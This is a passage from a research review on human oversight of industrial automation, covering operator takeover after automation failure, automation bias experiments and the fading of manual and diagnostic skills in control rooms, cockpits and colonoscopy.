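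This objection is only partly right. The stuck valve kept the conditions for the next step of the procedure from being met, so the software could not continue. From the crew's point of view, an automatic function had stopped at an awkward moment, which is one way a learned agent can fail. But it stopped at a known step, for a reason the crew could find, and the software gave them no false information. The study therefore provides little evidence about an agent that keeps running when it is wrong.

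Their criticism of the awareness measure is stronger. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight process readings had been, and the researchers scored how often these ratings agreed with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues add that the answers may partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. General knowledge can't explain the result by itself, because the same crews, with the same knowledge, worked in all four conditions. Something did improve with automation, possibly the operators' grasp of what the scenario was about. It is unknown whether they knew the current values, which they would need in a takeover.

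With more automation, however, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty and poorer cooperation with the software. In the figures Jamieson and Skraaning presented, the degree of automation accounted for 20% of the variation in the first rating and 41% in the second. They reply that the crews may simply have disliked unfamiliar software, and that the lumberjack effect is a prediction about performance, which did not fall. These points are reasonable, but it is hard to accept one questionnaire as proof of better awareness while setting aside another in which the same people describe trouble keeping up. The ratings don't establish the effect, but they are a good reason not to rule it out.

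The sample was also small. Response time is measured for a whole crew rather than for each member, so there were only eight measurements per condition. In a plain comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if its average is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. A moderate decline could easily have gone unnoticed. This objection is now weaker, because Jamieson and Skraaning then added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant difference in response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the power of the larger analysis at 0.94. Power depends on the assumed effect size, so a small decline remains possible, but a large one in this kind of task now looks unlikely.

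Finally, the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off. This is a valid objection but the least important one, because a takeover depends on how well operators handle failures. In an earlier Halden experiment that did measure routine work, automated procedures made that work more efficient and had no effect on failure handling, awareness or workload. The participants in that experiment worked alone, and most were engineers rather than licensed operators.

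Wickens and colleagues do not raise a further problem, which is that every crew met a stuck relief valve in all four scenarios. The task stayed hard because the faults differed in detail and some crews never found the block-valve solution. But after the first scenario no crew can have been very surprised that a valve had stuck, whereas an operator whose agent has worked for four years will be very surprised by such a fault.

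The other realistic studies that Jamieson and Skraaning cite are inconclusive. One, on routing drones, had only six participants, and its results leaned towards the lumberjack effect but were not statistically significant. On this evidence, the effect is well supported for novices on simple tasks but unproven for professionals, and nobody has properly tested it on automation that gives wrong output.

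### Rail signallers and a closed platform

*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, provides evidence from another kind of control room. Rail signallers decide which route each train takes through a junction or station. An interlocking system prevents them from sending two trains into the same section of track and, like a plant's safety system, works independently of its operators. In the study, six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, used a training simulator that worked like their own workstations.

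Each signaller ran the same half hour of timetable three times. In one run he set every route by hand. In another he could set fixed paths that trains then followed automatically. In the most automated run, a system called Automatic Route Setting chose routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. Halfway through each run, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed. Signallers cannot rely on Automatic Route Setting in such a disruption because its algorithms do not cover every circumstance, so they had to work around it.

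| Automation | Workload before closure (scale of 1 to 9) | Workload after closure | Performance over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes set by hand | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
| Fixed automatic paths | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| Automatic Route Setting | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

During the disruption, workload roughly doubled with the most automation and rose by about a quarter with none, though it remained lowest with the most automation. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the steep rise reflects the effort of getting back into the task. Their observations fit this, because signallers spent far more time sitting back and watching with Automatic Route Setting, and much of that stopped when the platform closed.

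They also used more "reminders", which are software markers that block both manual and automatic route-setting over a piece of track. Reminders are meant as safety devices, but signallers commonly use them to control the automation. In effect, they took over the affected part of the station and left the system to run the rest, which worked because they knew how to restrict where the system could set routes.

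Balfe and colleagues did not measure how much awareness the signallers had lost, because there was no validated method for rail. The simulator gave one performance score for the whole run, so a good first half could have masked a fall after the closure. The calm period was also only fifteen minutes, which is short compared with a night shift. Most importantly, a researcher told the signallers what had gone wrong, so the study did not test whether they could discover a disruption themselves before recovering from it. On the benzene column, the operator is most likely to lose time discovering the problem.

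### What counts as a failure of the automation

The argument over the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to ask what an automation failure is. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that researchers have defined it either too narrowly, counting only faults in the automation itself, or too broadly, counting any surprising behaviour. Under the broad definition, two researchers who study "automation failure" may be studying different things.

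One proposal uses three aviation incidents to divide automation failures into three categories. An elementary failure is a fault inside the automation, such as a programming error or loss of power. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed but receive false readings, operate outside the conditions its designers planned for, or hide another component's failure by compensating for it. The third category covers designs that people cannot follow, such as those with hidden modes.

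The agent on the benzene column fails systemically. Its software runs without a fault and every valve responds correctly, but the feed is outside its training range. A company that looked only for elementary failures would find nothing wrong until the column flooded. Operators have little use for the distinction between elementary and systemic failures during the event. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that operators care about the function and regard any loss or error in it as a failure of the automation.

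Critics of the scheme note that nobody has shown people respond differently to each category. Experiments could settle this, but few have included systemic failures. Reviewers sorted 93 driving studies into these categories and found only two that included such failures. By 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson were running simulator experiments on systemic failures in nuclear plants, but they had not yet established whether these failures cause operators particular trouble.

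### When the agent itself fails

The nuclear results are mildly reassuring about cases where a learned agent stops and announces that it has stopped. Licensed crews coped when a procedure aid could go no further, however much of the work it had been doing. But the crews could see which step of a written procedure the aid had reached, whereas a learned policy may show the operator only its latest action.

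An agent that keeps running outside its training range is more dangerous, and the nuclear study did not test this. The rail study comes closer, since Automatic Route Setting was unreliable once the platform closed. But the signallers had been told of the closure and had years of experience with how the system behaved. An operator without that warning and experience may follow the agent's wrong advice, a form of automation bias, or may not look at the column at all.

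Until someone runs that experiment, engineers should assume that the operator's picture of the process is out of date when the warning comes. The extra displays and few minutes of margin this requires may prove unnecessary, but without them, an operator whose picture is out of date would have to work out what the column is doing while it floods.

Leaving operators some of the work might help them keep a more current understanding of the process. On the railway, fixed automatic paths produced about two thirds of the performance improvement that Automatic Route Setting did, with a much smaller increase in workload when the platform closed. A refinery could similarly let the agent control the steam while the operator controls the reflux. This arrangement suits some units better than others. Yokkaichi's staff say one person cannot work their column's two valves at once, and an agent trained to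 move both would need retraining before it could share them with an operator.

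## Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. An operator who has lost track of the process knows little that she could use to check the machine's advice. The bias can prevent a takeover altogether, because an operator who believes the agent's output sees no reason to take control.

### Omission and commission errors

An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning, although other information showed a problem. A commission error is following a machine's wrong recommendation. On the benzene column, the operator makes an omission error if she waits for the temperature alarm, which stays silent, and never looks at the rising pressure drop. She makes a commission error if the agent wrongly recommends more steam and she adds it.

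The more important error depends on the agent's job. Operators are prone to commission errors when a tool only advises them. When an agent moves the valves itself, the operator has no recommendation to accept or reject, and her likely mistake is to leave it running. CAISO's outage reviewers could make either error, because an agent may flag the wrong request or miss a dangerous one.

Complacency, a related fault, means monitoring and checking a machine too little. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how it overlaps with automation bias. An operator who accepts a diagnosis without looking at the instruments is complacent, and if the diagnosis is wrong she also makes a commission error. If she reads the instruments, sees that they contradict the diagnosis, and still accepts it, she shows automation bias without complacency.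 Complacency does no visible harm while the machine is right, so researchers have to measure it by what people check.

### An aid that is right 98% of the time

An operator who follows an aid's wrong advice is not necessarily biased. Suppose the aid is right 98% of the time and her own diagnoses are right 91% of the time. Always following the aid produces 2 errors in 100 cases and always ignoring it produces 9, so following it is the better of those two policies.

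Usually she can also check before acting. Let p be the aid's reliability, d the chance that a check exposes wrong advice, L the loss from following wrong advice, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

(1 − p) · d · L > c

With p = 0.98 and d = 0.9, checking is worthwhile only if the loss is more than about 56 times the cost of the check. The operator should check the pressure drop when the advice concerns the column, because the reading takes seconds and flooding can mean hours of lost production. She can often skip the check if the advice is a small setpoint change that she can reverse a minute later.

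The 98% is also an average over familiar and unfamiliar feed. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recommendations with 20 errors, the agent might make 5 errors in the 975 cases where the feed is within its training range and 15 in the 25 cases where it is outside. The agent would then be right 99.5% of the time on familiar feed but only 40% of the time on unfamiliar feed. An operator who knows that the benzene content has jumped to 75% should go by the 40% figure, but she can do so only if someone has calculated it and told her.

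Following the automated aid was an error of judgement if available readings contradicted it, the operator had time to check them, and the possible damage justified checking. If the instruments agreed with the aid, or she had only seconds to act, her decision was reasonable even though it turned out to be wrong. Investigators who know the outcome will be tempted to blame her in both cases.

### A wrong diagnosis after eighteen right ones

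Manzey and colleagues tested how often people follow a wrong diagnosis that the instruments contradict. They used AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, whose demands resemble those of a control room. Valves block, leak or stick open, and sensors fail. When a master alarm comes on, the participant has to find the cause and order the right repair, then control the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. Most readings stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, so the researchers could record which ones each person checked.

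The 56 participants in the first experiment were engineering students who had never done the task. After a training session, they worked through five 40-minute blocks. One group worked by hand throughout, and three groups had an aid in blocks 2 to 4. The simplest aid gave a diagnosis. A second aid also listed the actions to take, and the most automated one carried them out once the participant confirmed. The researchers warned the participants that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one at the end of block 4.

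| Aid | Participants who misdiagnosed the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, list and automatic repair | 5 of 14 (36%) |

The instruments gave enough information to find the fault, since 13 of the 14 people without an aid found it. The aid therefore caused most of the errors in the other groups. The differences between the three aids were not significant, though groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. By contrast, an earlier study that Manzey and colleagues summarise, of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, found that wrong advice made the pilots perform worse than with no aid, and that the harm was greater when the aid also recommended a response.

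The aids still did more good than harm in this experiment. When the aids were right, students who had them diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91% for students without them. Over all 19 faults, this works out to roughly 0.4 wrong diagnoses per student with an aid and 1.7 without. The balance would change if the aid's rare mistakes fell on the most dangerous faults. That might happen with a learned agent, because it is most likely to fail in conditions it has not encountered before.

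In block 5, when everyone worked by hand again, students who had used either of the simpler aids kept the oxygen level in range better than they had in block 1, while those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse. Their ability to diagnose faults had not declined. Manzey and colleagues call these signs of skill loss weak, and the students had used an aid for only two hours, which is a short time to lose a skill.

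Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, but those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

### What experience with the aid changes

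A second experiment, with 88 engineering students, tested this suspicion and also whether bias grows as an aid keeps giving correct diagnoses. All the students used the most automated aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Half of them had already seen it fail once, at the start of the session.

| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
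|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

Students trusted the aid more as it kept being right, but their automation bias did not increase. Those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made no more errors than those who had seen 5. Seeing the aid fail once cut the error rate from 20% to 5%. Students who had seen the failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and they kept this up even as their trust recovered.

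Operators may still become less careful after an agent has worked well for years. The longest experimental session lasted two hours, whereas the agent at Yokkaichi has run for more than four years. Manzey and colleagues also note that laboratory studies are limited because they have to fit into hours what takes months or years in a plant.

To find out why students followed the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation right after each decision and asked them what they had seen. Of the 11 students who accepted the diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings. Another 4 had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and 3 of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway.

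In a control room, a log showing that the operator opened the right display does not prove she checked the advice, and requiring her to open it would not guarantee a check either.

Neither experiment tested omission errors, because the master alarm came on for every fault and the students always knew that something was wrong. When an agent silently compensates for a change in feed, the operator gets no such alarm, and the error rate could be quite different.

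### An AI adviser in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Researchers in Turin, Dublin and elsewhere built an adviser that includes learned agents and tested it in a simulated chemical plant. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the full experiment, in which 92 volunteers worked in four groups with different alarm displays and procedures. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, and some were doctoral students or professors.

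Two of these groups had the same prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, but only one had the adviser, so comparing them shows what the adviser adds. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports 47 participants in this comparison, although the two groups, 23 without the adviser and 25 with it, add up to 48. On average, these participants rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5, and they trained for 30 to 45 minutes after a short introductory video.

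The plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air and has 80 alarms, including some irrelevant ones. Each participant faced three faults in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes:

1. The automatic control of the nitrogen that keeps up the pressure in the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the flow by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and reduce the pump power in the meantime.
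3. A cooling control failed, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator dealt with the cause.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, explain how the adviser works. Its core is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links faults, readings and possible actions and puts a cost on each bad outcome. The researchers built it mainly from the physical equations of the process. When the readings are less likely in combination than they would be if they were independent, the software looks for a fault that would explain the conflict. It then calculates the expected utility of each possible action aᵢ:

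EU(aᵢ) = Σⱼ U(aᵢ, hⱼ) · P(hⱼ | ε)

Here the hⱼ are the possible states of the plant, ε stands for the readings, and U is the value of taking an action in a given state. The adviser recommends the action with the highest expected utility, looking at most ten minutes ahead.

The diagram gives its advice as ranges. For the first fault, it recommends a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour. A reinforcement learning agent trained for that fault then supplies an exact value, such as 5.6. If the agent's value falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range. This limits the damage a faulty agent can do, provided the diagram is right. If the diagram has identified the wrong fault, the range is wrong too, and an exact number inside it may make the advice look more certain than it is.

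The adviser made participants faster, most clearly on the first two faults:

| Fault | Seconds to first control action, without adviser | With adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control | 276 | 107 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 |
| Reactor cooling | 190 | 117 |

The third fault required the participant to adjust the cooling frequently while also handling alarms. The difference on this fault was not statistically significant, and overall performance was no better with the adviser.

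The results for workload are weaker. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the adviser reduced it, but overall scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59), and only frustration was lower with the adviser. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (2025), Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues analysed body measurements from 41 participants. People with the adviser had smaller pupils (p = 0.003), which usually indicates less mental effort, but their heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly from those of the other group. Pupils also shrink in brighter light, and eye tracking showed that the two groups looked at different parts of the screens, so the pupil result may not reflect effort alone.

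### Conflicting reports on situation awareness

In 2024 Mietkiewicz and colleagues reported that situation awareness was lower with the adviser. Abbas and colleagues, drawing on the same experiment, also reported lower awareness in their results section, but wrote in their abstract and conclusion that it rose.

Part of the confusion comes from using two measures of awareness. Participants rated their own awareness after each scenario, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference in these ratings. The researchers also asked three questions during the scenarios, and the group with the adviser scored significantly worse on these. The scoring of the self-ratings may have added to the confusion. Abbas and colleagues print a formula that subtracts the supply of attention from the demand for it, so a low score would be good, while Amazu and colleagues give the usual formula, in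 which a low score is bad.

The live questions are the better evidence that awareness fell, but the first two differed between the groups. The researchers asked participants without the adviser which alarm they should verify first and why it had gone off. They asked participants with the adviser what its suggestion was about and whether it was clear. The scorers also knew who had the adviser. The third question, about what would change in the plant after the participant's action, was the same for everyone. The group with the adviser apparently scored lower on that one as well, so the different questions are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

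Within that group, people who followed the suggestions more closely scored higher on the live questions. Abbas and colleagues take this as a sign that following the adviser is associated with better awareness. But two of the three questions were about the suggestions, so people who had read the suggestions carefully were bound to do well.

Neither measure captures automation bias. The papers describe no trial in which the adviser was wrong, so there was no planned opportunity for a commission error. Abbas and colleagues also treated the learned agent's value as the best possible action and counted departures from it as errors, so a participant who copied every number without thinking would get a perfect score. Both papers warn that operators may rely on the adviser too much. The lower awareness scores make this concern sensible, but the experiment could not have confirmed it.

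### Predicting that an operator will fail

Abbas and colleagues also built a model to predict, during a scenario, whether the participant would fail to control the plant. They used a hidden Markov model, which treats a stream of data as the product of a few hidden states and estimates which state is active at each moment. The data were process readings, alarms and measures of the participant's actions, such as the number of procedures opened. The model assigned each second to one of three states, one of which appeared only in the records of participants who failed. The researchers report 95.8% accuracy for the reactor-cooling scenario.

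A supervisor could use such a warning to send help before the operator runs out of time. But Abbas and colleagues do not report how many people or seconds the percentage covers, and they do not describe testing the model on participants outside its training data. They decided which state meant failure by comparing the model's output with the list of people who had failed. Accuracy can also be high when failures are rare, even if the model detects none of them. If 5 of 48 participants had failed, a model that predicted success for everyone would have been right about 90% of the time.

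The researchers say the model could forecast failure well in advance, but they give no average warning time to compare with the time budget. The data also include the state of the plant, so the model may partly be detecting a reactor that is already overheating, which a temperature alarm can do more simply. A better test would be to fit the model to some participants, apply it to others, and measure how many failures it caught, how early, and how many false warnings it gave.

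### Remedies

Researchers have proposed many more remedies than they have tested. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, reviewed 81 studies and examined 25 recent ones in detail. Only 11 of the 25 included a user-centred assessment, and few measured trust rigorously. The evidence is also less varied than 25 independent studies would be, because four of the papers come from the formaldehyde project.

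The best-supported remedy is to let people see the aid fail, which reduced errors from 20% to 5% among the students in Manzey's experiment. Practice with failing aids is therefore a promising form of training, although no student in the experiment waited more than two hours for the next failure.

Another proposal is to show several options with the evidence for and against each, as TenneT's GridOptions does. None of the experiments described here compared such a display with a single recommendation. One likely advantage is that operators have to compare the options, because they cannot accept them all at once. But most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment had the contrary evidence open in front of them, so showing more evidence may not be enough.

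A display could instead show what each explanation predicts beside the actual reading. On the benzene column, the pressure drop would be low if there were too little steam, but would rise as the agent added steam if there were extra benzene. An operator who sees both predictions next to a rising pressure drop has a reason to doubt the advice to add more steam. The comparison takes time, so engineers would have to test whether operators can make it within the time budget.

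Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest a "What If" display that would show the likely consequences of following the advice. The influence diagram can already calculate these, but the researchers have not tested the display with users. The display would also repeat the diagram's mistakes. If the diagram identifies the wrong fault, its forecast will make the wrong action look good, so the operator would still need a reading that does not depend on the diagram.

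Automating fewer tasks only partly reduces automation bias. In the first capsule experiment, the aid that only offered a diagnosis misled participants about as often as the one that also did the repair. However, participants with simpler aids were more likely to make checks that took effort. To confirm a diagnosis of the most complex faults, participants had to try a control action and watch its effect, and users of the most automated aid tended to skip this step.

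A forced delay might help with that. In an older study of a similar task, which Manzey and colleagues discuss, the most automated aid waited a fixed time before carrying out its plan, so that the operator could veto it. Its users spent more time checking than users of a less automated aid, possibly because confirming quickly gained them nothing. Differences in time pressure and practice make that result hard to interpret. On a column that is about to flood, the delay would also use up part of the time available to respond.

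Mietkiewicz and colleagues also recommend that operators use the adviser only when time is too short for the ordinary procedures, and otherwise work through the procedures. This would keep operators involved on quiet days, but they would then rely on the adviser mainly when they have little time to notice that it is wrong.

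## Loss of manual and diagnostic skill

An operator who sees that the agent is wrong still has to control the process better than the agent does, which takes both manual and diagnostic skill. Manual skill is the ability to bring a distillation column back to its setpoint by hand without making it oscillate. Diagnostic skill is the ability to work out why it left the setpoint. An operator can have one without the other. She may steady the column without noticing that the feed has changed, or notice the extra benzene in the feed at once but then cut the steam too hard.

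### Three meanings of deskilling

People use the word "deskilling" for three problems. An operator may lose a skill because the agent now does the work. Someone who joins after the agent is installed may never acquire the skill. An experienced operator may keep the skill but lose the confidence to use it.

All three could occur on a single column. At Yokkaichi, veterans who worked the two valves by hand before 2022 may be forgetting how, and anyone hired since may never have learned. During the 35-day trial, operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the agent. They had set those valves themselves until the trial began and can hardly have forgotten how, so they hesitated for another reason, perhaps lost confidence or doubt about permission.

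A refresher course helps a veteran who is out of practice, but a newcomer who never learned manual control needs full training in it. An operator who has lost only confidence may just need some successful practice in a simulator. Researchers have studied lost skill far more than lost confidence. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, mentions a study of military physicians returning from deployment, who felt less confident about procedures they had seldom performed while away (a correlation of 0.64). Their skill may also have declined, which would justify their lower confidence.

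### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur and colleagues produced the classic estimate of skill loss in 1998 by pooling 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel reports that they found almost no loss within a day and a loss of about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. A loss of one standard deviation puts an average performer at the 16th percentile of freshly trained people. Cognitive tasks, which involve problem-solving and decisions, showed a larger loss (1.15) than physical ones (0.75). *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis, also linked greater cognitive demands to greater decay. Diagnostic skill may therefore decline faster than manual skill.

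The figure for more than a year comes from only three results. The loss was about 1.0 after one to seven days but only 0.65 after one to three months. People don't recover a skill by leaving it unused for longer, so the studies at different intervals must have used different tasks or people. The 1998 analysis is good evidence that unused skills fade, but a plant manager can't use it to predict how many months an operator's skills will last.

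Tatel collected many more studies and fitted a line to them. For measures of accuracy, the change in performance d after t months, in standard deviations, was

d = −0.25 − 0.08t

This gives a loss of about 1.2 after a year. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal article that evidently uses almost the same data, reports that people lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months.

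These analyses included only skills with a physical component, so they don't cover pure diagnosis. Nearly half of the intervals in Tatel's data were shorter than a week, and results varied widely between studies even at the same interval. Tatel also suspects that the line understates the loss, because many researchers averaged several attempts and people relearn as they go. An operator who takes over a flooding column may get only one attempt, so first-attempt performance is the more relevant measure.

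### Forgetting how to start a plant

The experiments closest to control-room work come from Ruhr University Bochum. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated wastewater plant. The students had to set valves and heaters in the right order and at the right times, within three or four minutes. Each of the three experiments had 80 students and a different task. The first task was a fixed sequence of 13 steps. In the second, the final steps depended on a temperature. In the third, the students had to run two sequences at the same time.

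Training took two hours in week 1. In week 2, a quarter of the students in each experiment practised the start-up four times with the manual. Another quarter did it once without help, as a test. A third group did "symbolic rehearsal", which meant written exercises such as putting the steps in order, and the rest did nothing. In week 3, everyone started the plant again without help. The table shows how many litres of purified gas they produced on their first attempt.

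| Refresher in week 2 | Fixed sequence | Steps that depend on a temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 19 | 44 |
| Practice | 207 | 106 | 294 |
| Test | 135 | 160 | 159 |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 113 | 1 | 157 |

The students without a refresher had produced 337, 396 and 490 litres in week 1, so their output had fallen by 75% to 95% two weeks later. These figures somewhat exaggerate the loss, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best attempt in week 1 with their first attempt in week 3, but this doesn't affect the comparison between refreshers. After adjustment for students' performance in week 1, the type of refresher, including none, accounted for 13%, 18% and 35% of the variation in output in the three experiments.

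Across all three experiments, students with a refresher made fewer mistakes than those without, and practice reduced mistakes more than a test did. The results were weakest when the last steps depended on a temperature, where the three refreshers taken together did not significantly improve output or reduce mistakes, and students who had done written exercises produced almost nothing. This suggests that companies may not be able to rely on a quiz to refresh emergency skills.

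Although the practice group did better, Frank and Kluge suggest that a test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. But they describe both types as taking about 30 minutes. The practice group may also have done better simply because it started the plant four times and the test group only once.

These students were novices with two hours' training, and real operators usually have the written procedure beside them. Experience should slow the loss, though Frank and Kluge warn that experience does not prevent it. The experiments also tested memory for a procedure and did not require students to work out what was wrong with a plant, so the results provide little evidence about diagnosis.

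*What should I do now* describes a field study in which 24 trainee technicians in the chemical industry refreshed their emergency skills in virtual reality. They made fewer errors and responded faster afterwards. The trainees were still learning the job, so the study can't show how well such training restores an experienced technician's skills. The paper also notes that the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

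### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with automation for longer than almost any other profession. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. The researchers varied the amount of automation and disabled the system that warns of instrument failures.

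The 16 pilots still flew fairly well by hand, although only 2 of them ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells them how to steer. During arrival, pilots missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes by hand and 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble holding the right speed during an aborted landing.

Navigation without the flight computer was much worse. Only one pilot completed it without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. The pilots could still operate the old navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

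The pilots also had trouble diagnosing instrument failures. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. Refinery operators who rehearse the same three faults every year could have the same problem.

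The study has no measurements from before the pilots used automation, so it can't prove that they once did better. Its results fit those of an older experiment, which Casner and colleagues summarise, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and track their position.

The findings on diagnosis probably apply to control rooms, where operators also have to compare instruments that disagree. The reassuring result on hand flying may not apply, because an aircraft responds to the controls almost at once, whereas a column takes many minutes. An operator controlling a column by hand has to predict the effect of each move, so manual control is partly a cognitive skill. Casner and colleagues also stress that hand-flying skill lasts only if pilots first learned it well, and operators hired after an agent is introduced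 may not have learned manual control that well.

### Endoscopists who used AI

The most direct evidence on learned software comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 Polish study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined how well doctors did without the tool once they were used to it.

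*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study that compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before four centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. Nineteen doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies before, carried out all of them without AI. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised and suspected over-reliance on AI. Doctors who rely on a tool may search less carefully when it is off but still recognise an adenoma as well as before. That would be a change in habit rather than a loss of skill, and it might be easier to correct.

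The fall may also have other causes. Zhou points out that the patients differed between the two periods, that the study did not clearly describe how it selected them, and that it did not report how long doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

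A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after they used AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
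|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times those before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69, so a decline that large looks unlikely in the Norwegian group, but a smaller one is possible. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so their results are less certain.

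Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, concludes from a wider review that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such harm is. That is a fair judgement of the Polish result. We can learn little from either study about agents that move valves, because the doctors kept doing colonoscopies throughout and the software only pointed things out, which resembles decision support. An operator whose agent runs the column gets much less practice.

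### When an agent resolves 95% of upsets

Suppose a certain upset hits a column 40 times a year and five operators share the shifts equally. Without an agent, each operator handles eight a year, or one about every six and a half weeks. If N is the number of upsets a year, k the number of operators and r the share that the agent resolves, the average time in years between upsets for one operator is

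T = k / (N · (1 − r))

With r = 0.95, only two upsets a year reach a human, and each operator handles one every two and a half years on average. If upsets occur at random, an operator has a 67% chance of seeing none in a given year. With a better agent, at r = 0.99, the average gap grows to twelve and a half years, long enough for an operator to join and leave without handling one.

Two and a half years is longer than any interval Tatel used to fit the line, and far longer than the 6.5 months in which people lost half their gains in accuracy. The 5% of cases left to operators will also tend to be the hardest, as Bainbridge predicted, so operators no longer get the easy ones they used to learn from.

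Scheduled practice could fill much of the gap. Giving each of the five operators a half-hour simulator session every three months would take ten hours a year in total. Tatel found that people who had occasional chances to perform a skill kept their accuracy better, and Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarising research on how knowledge fades, says that even minor refreshers have an effect. Nobody in these studies tested whether three months is the right interval for a distillation column, and a real unit may need longer sessions, but even several times that amount of practice would cost little compared with an unplanned shutdown.

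### Whether freed time becomes practice

Agents could in principle improve operators' skills. An operator who no longer adjusts two valves every 15 minutes has time to train, and she may learn from an agent that operates the valves in ways nobody had thought of.

The results from pilots give little support to the first claim. Designers meant cockpit automation to give pilots more time to follow the flight, but their minds wandered about 20% of the time with the flight computer on, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This doesn't prove that mind wandering eroded their skill, since less able pilots may also be less attentive. It does show that people don't necessarily use free time to practise. In a plant, the company may also fill operators' free time by giving them more equipment to watch, as Honeywell's promise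 of wider responsibilities suggests.

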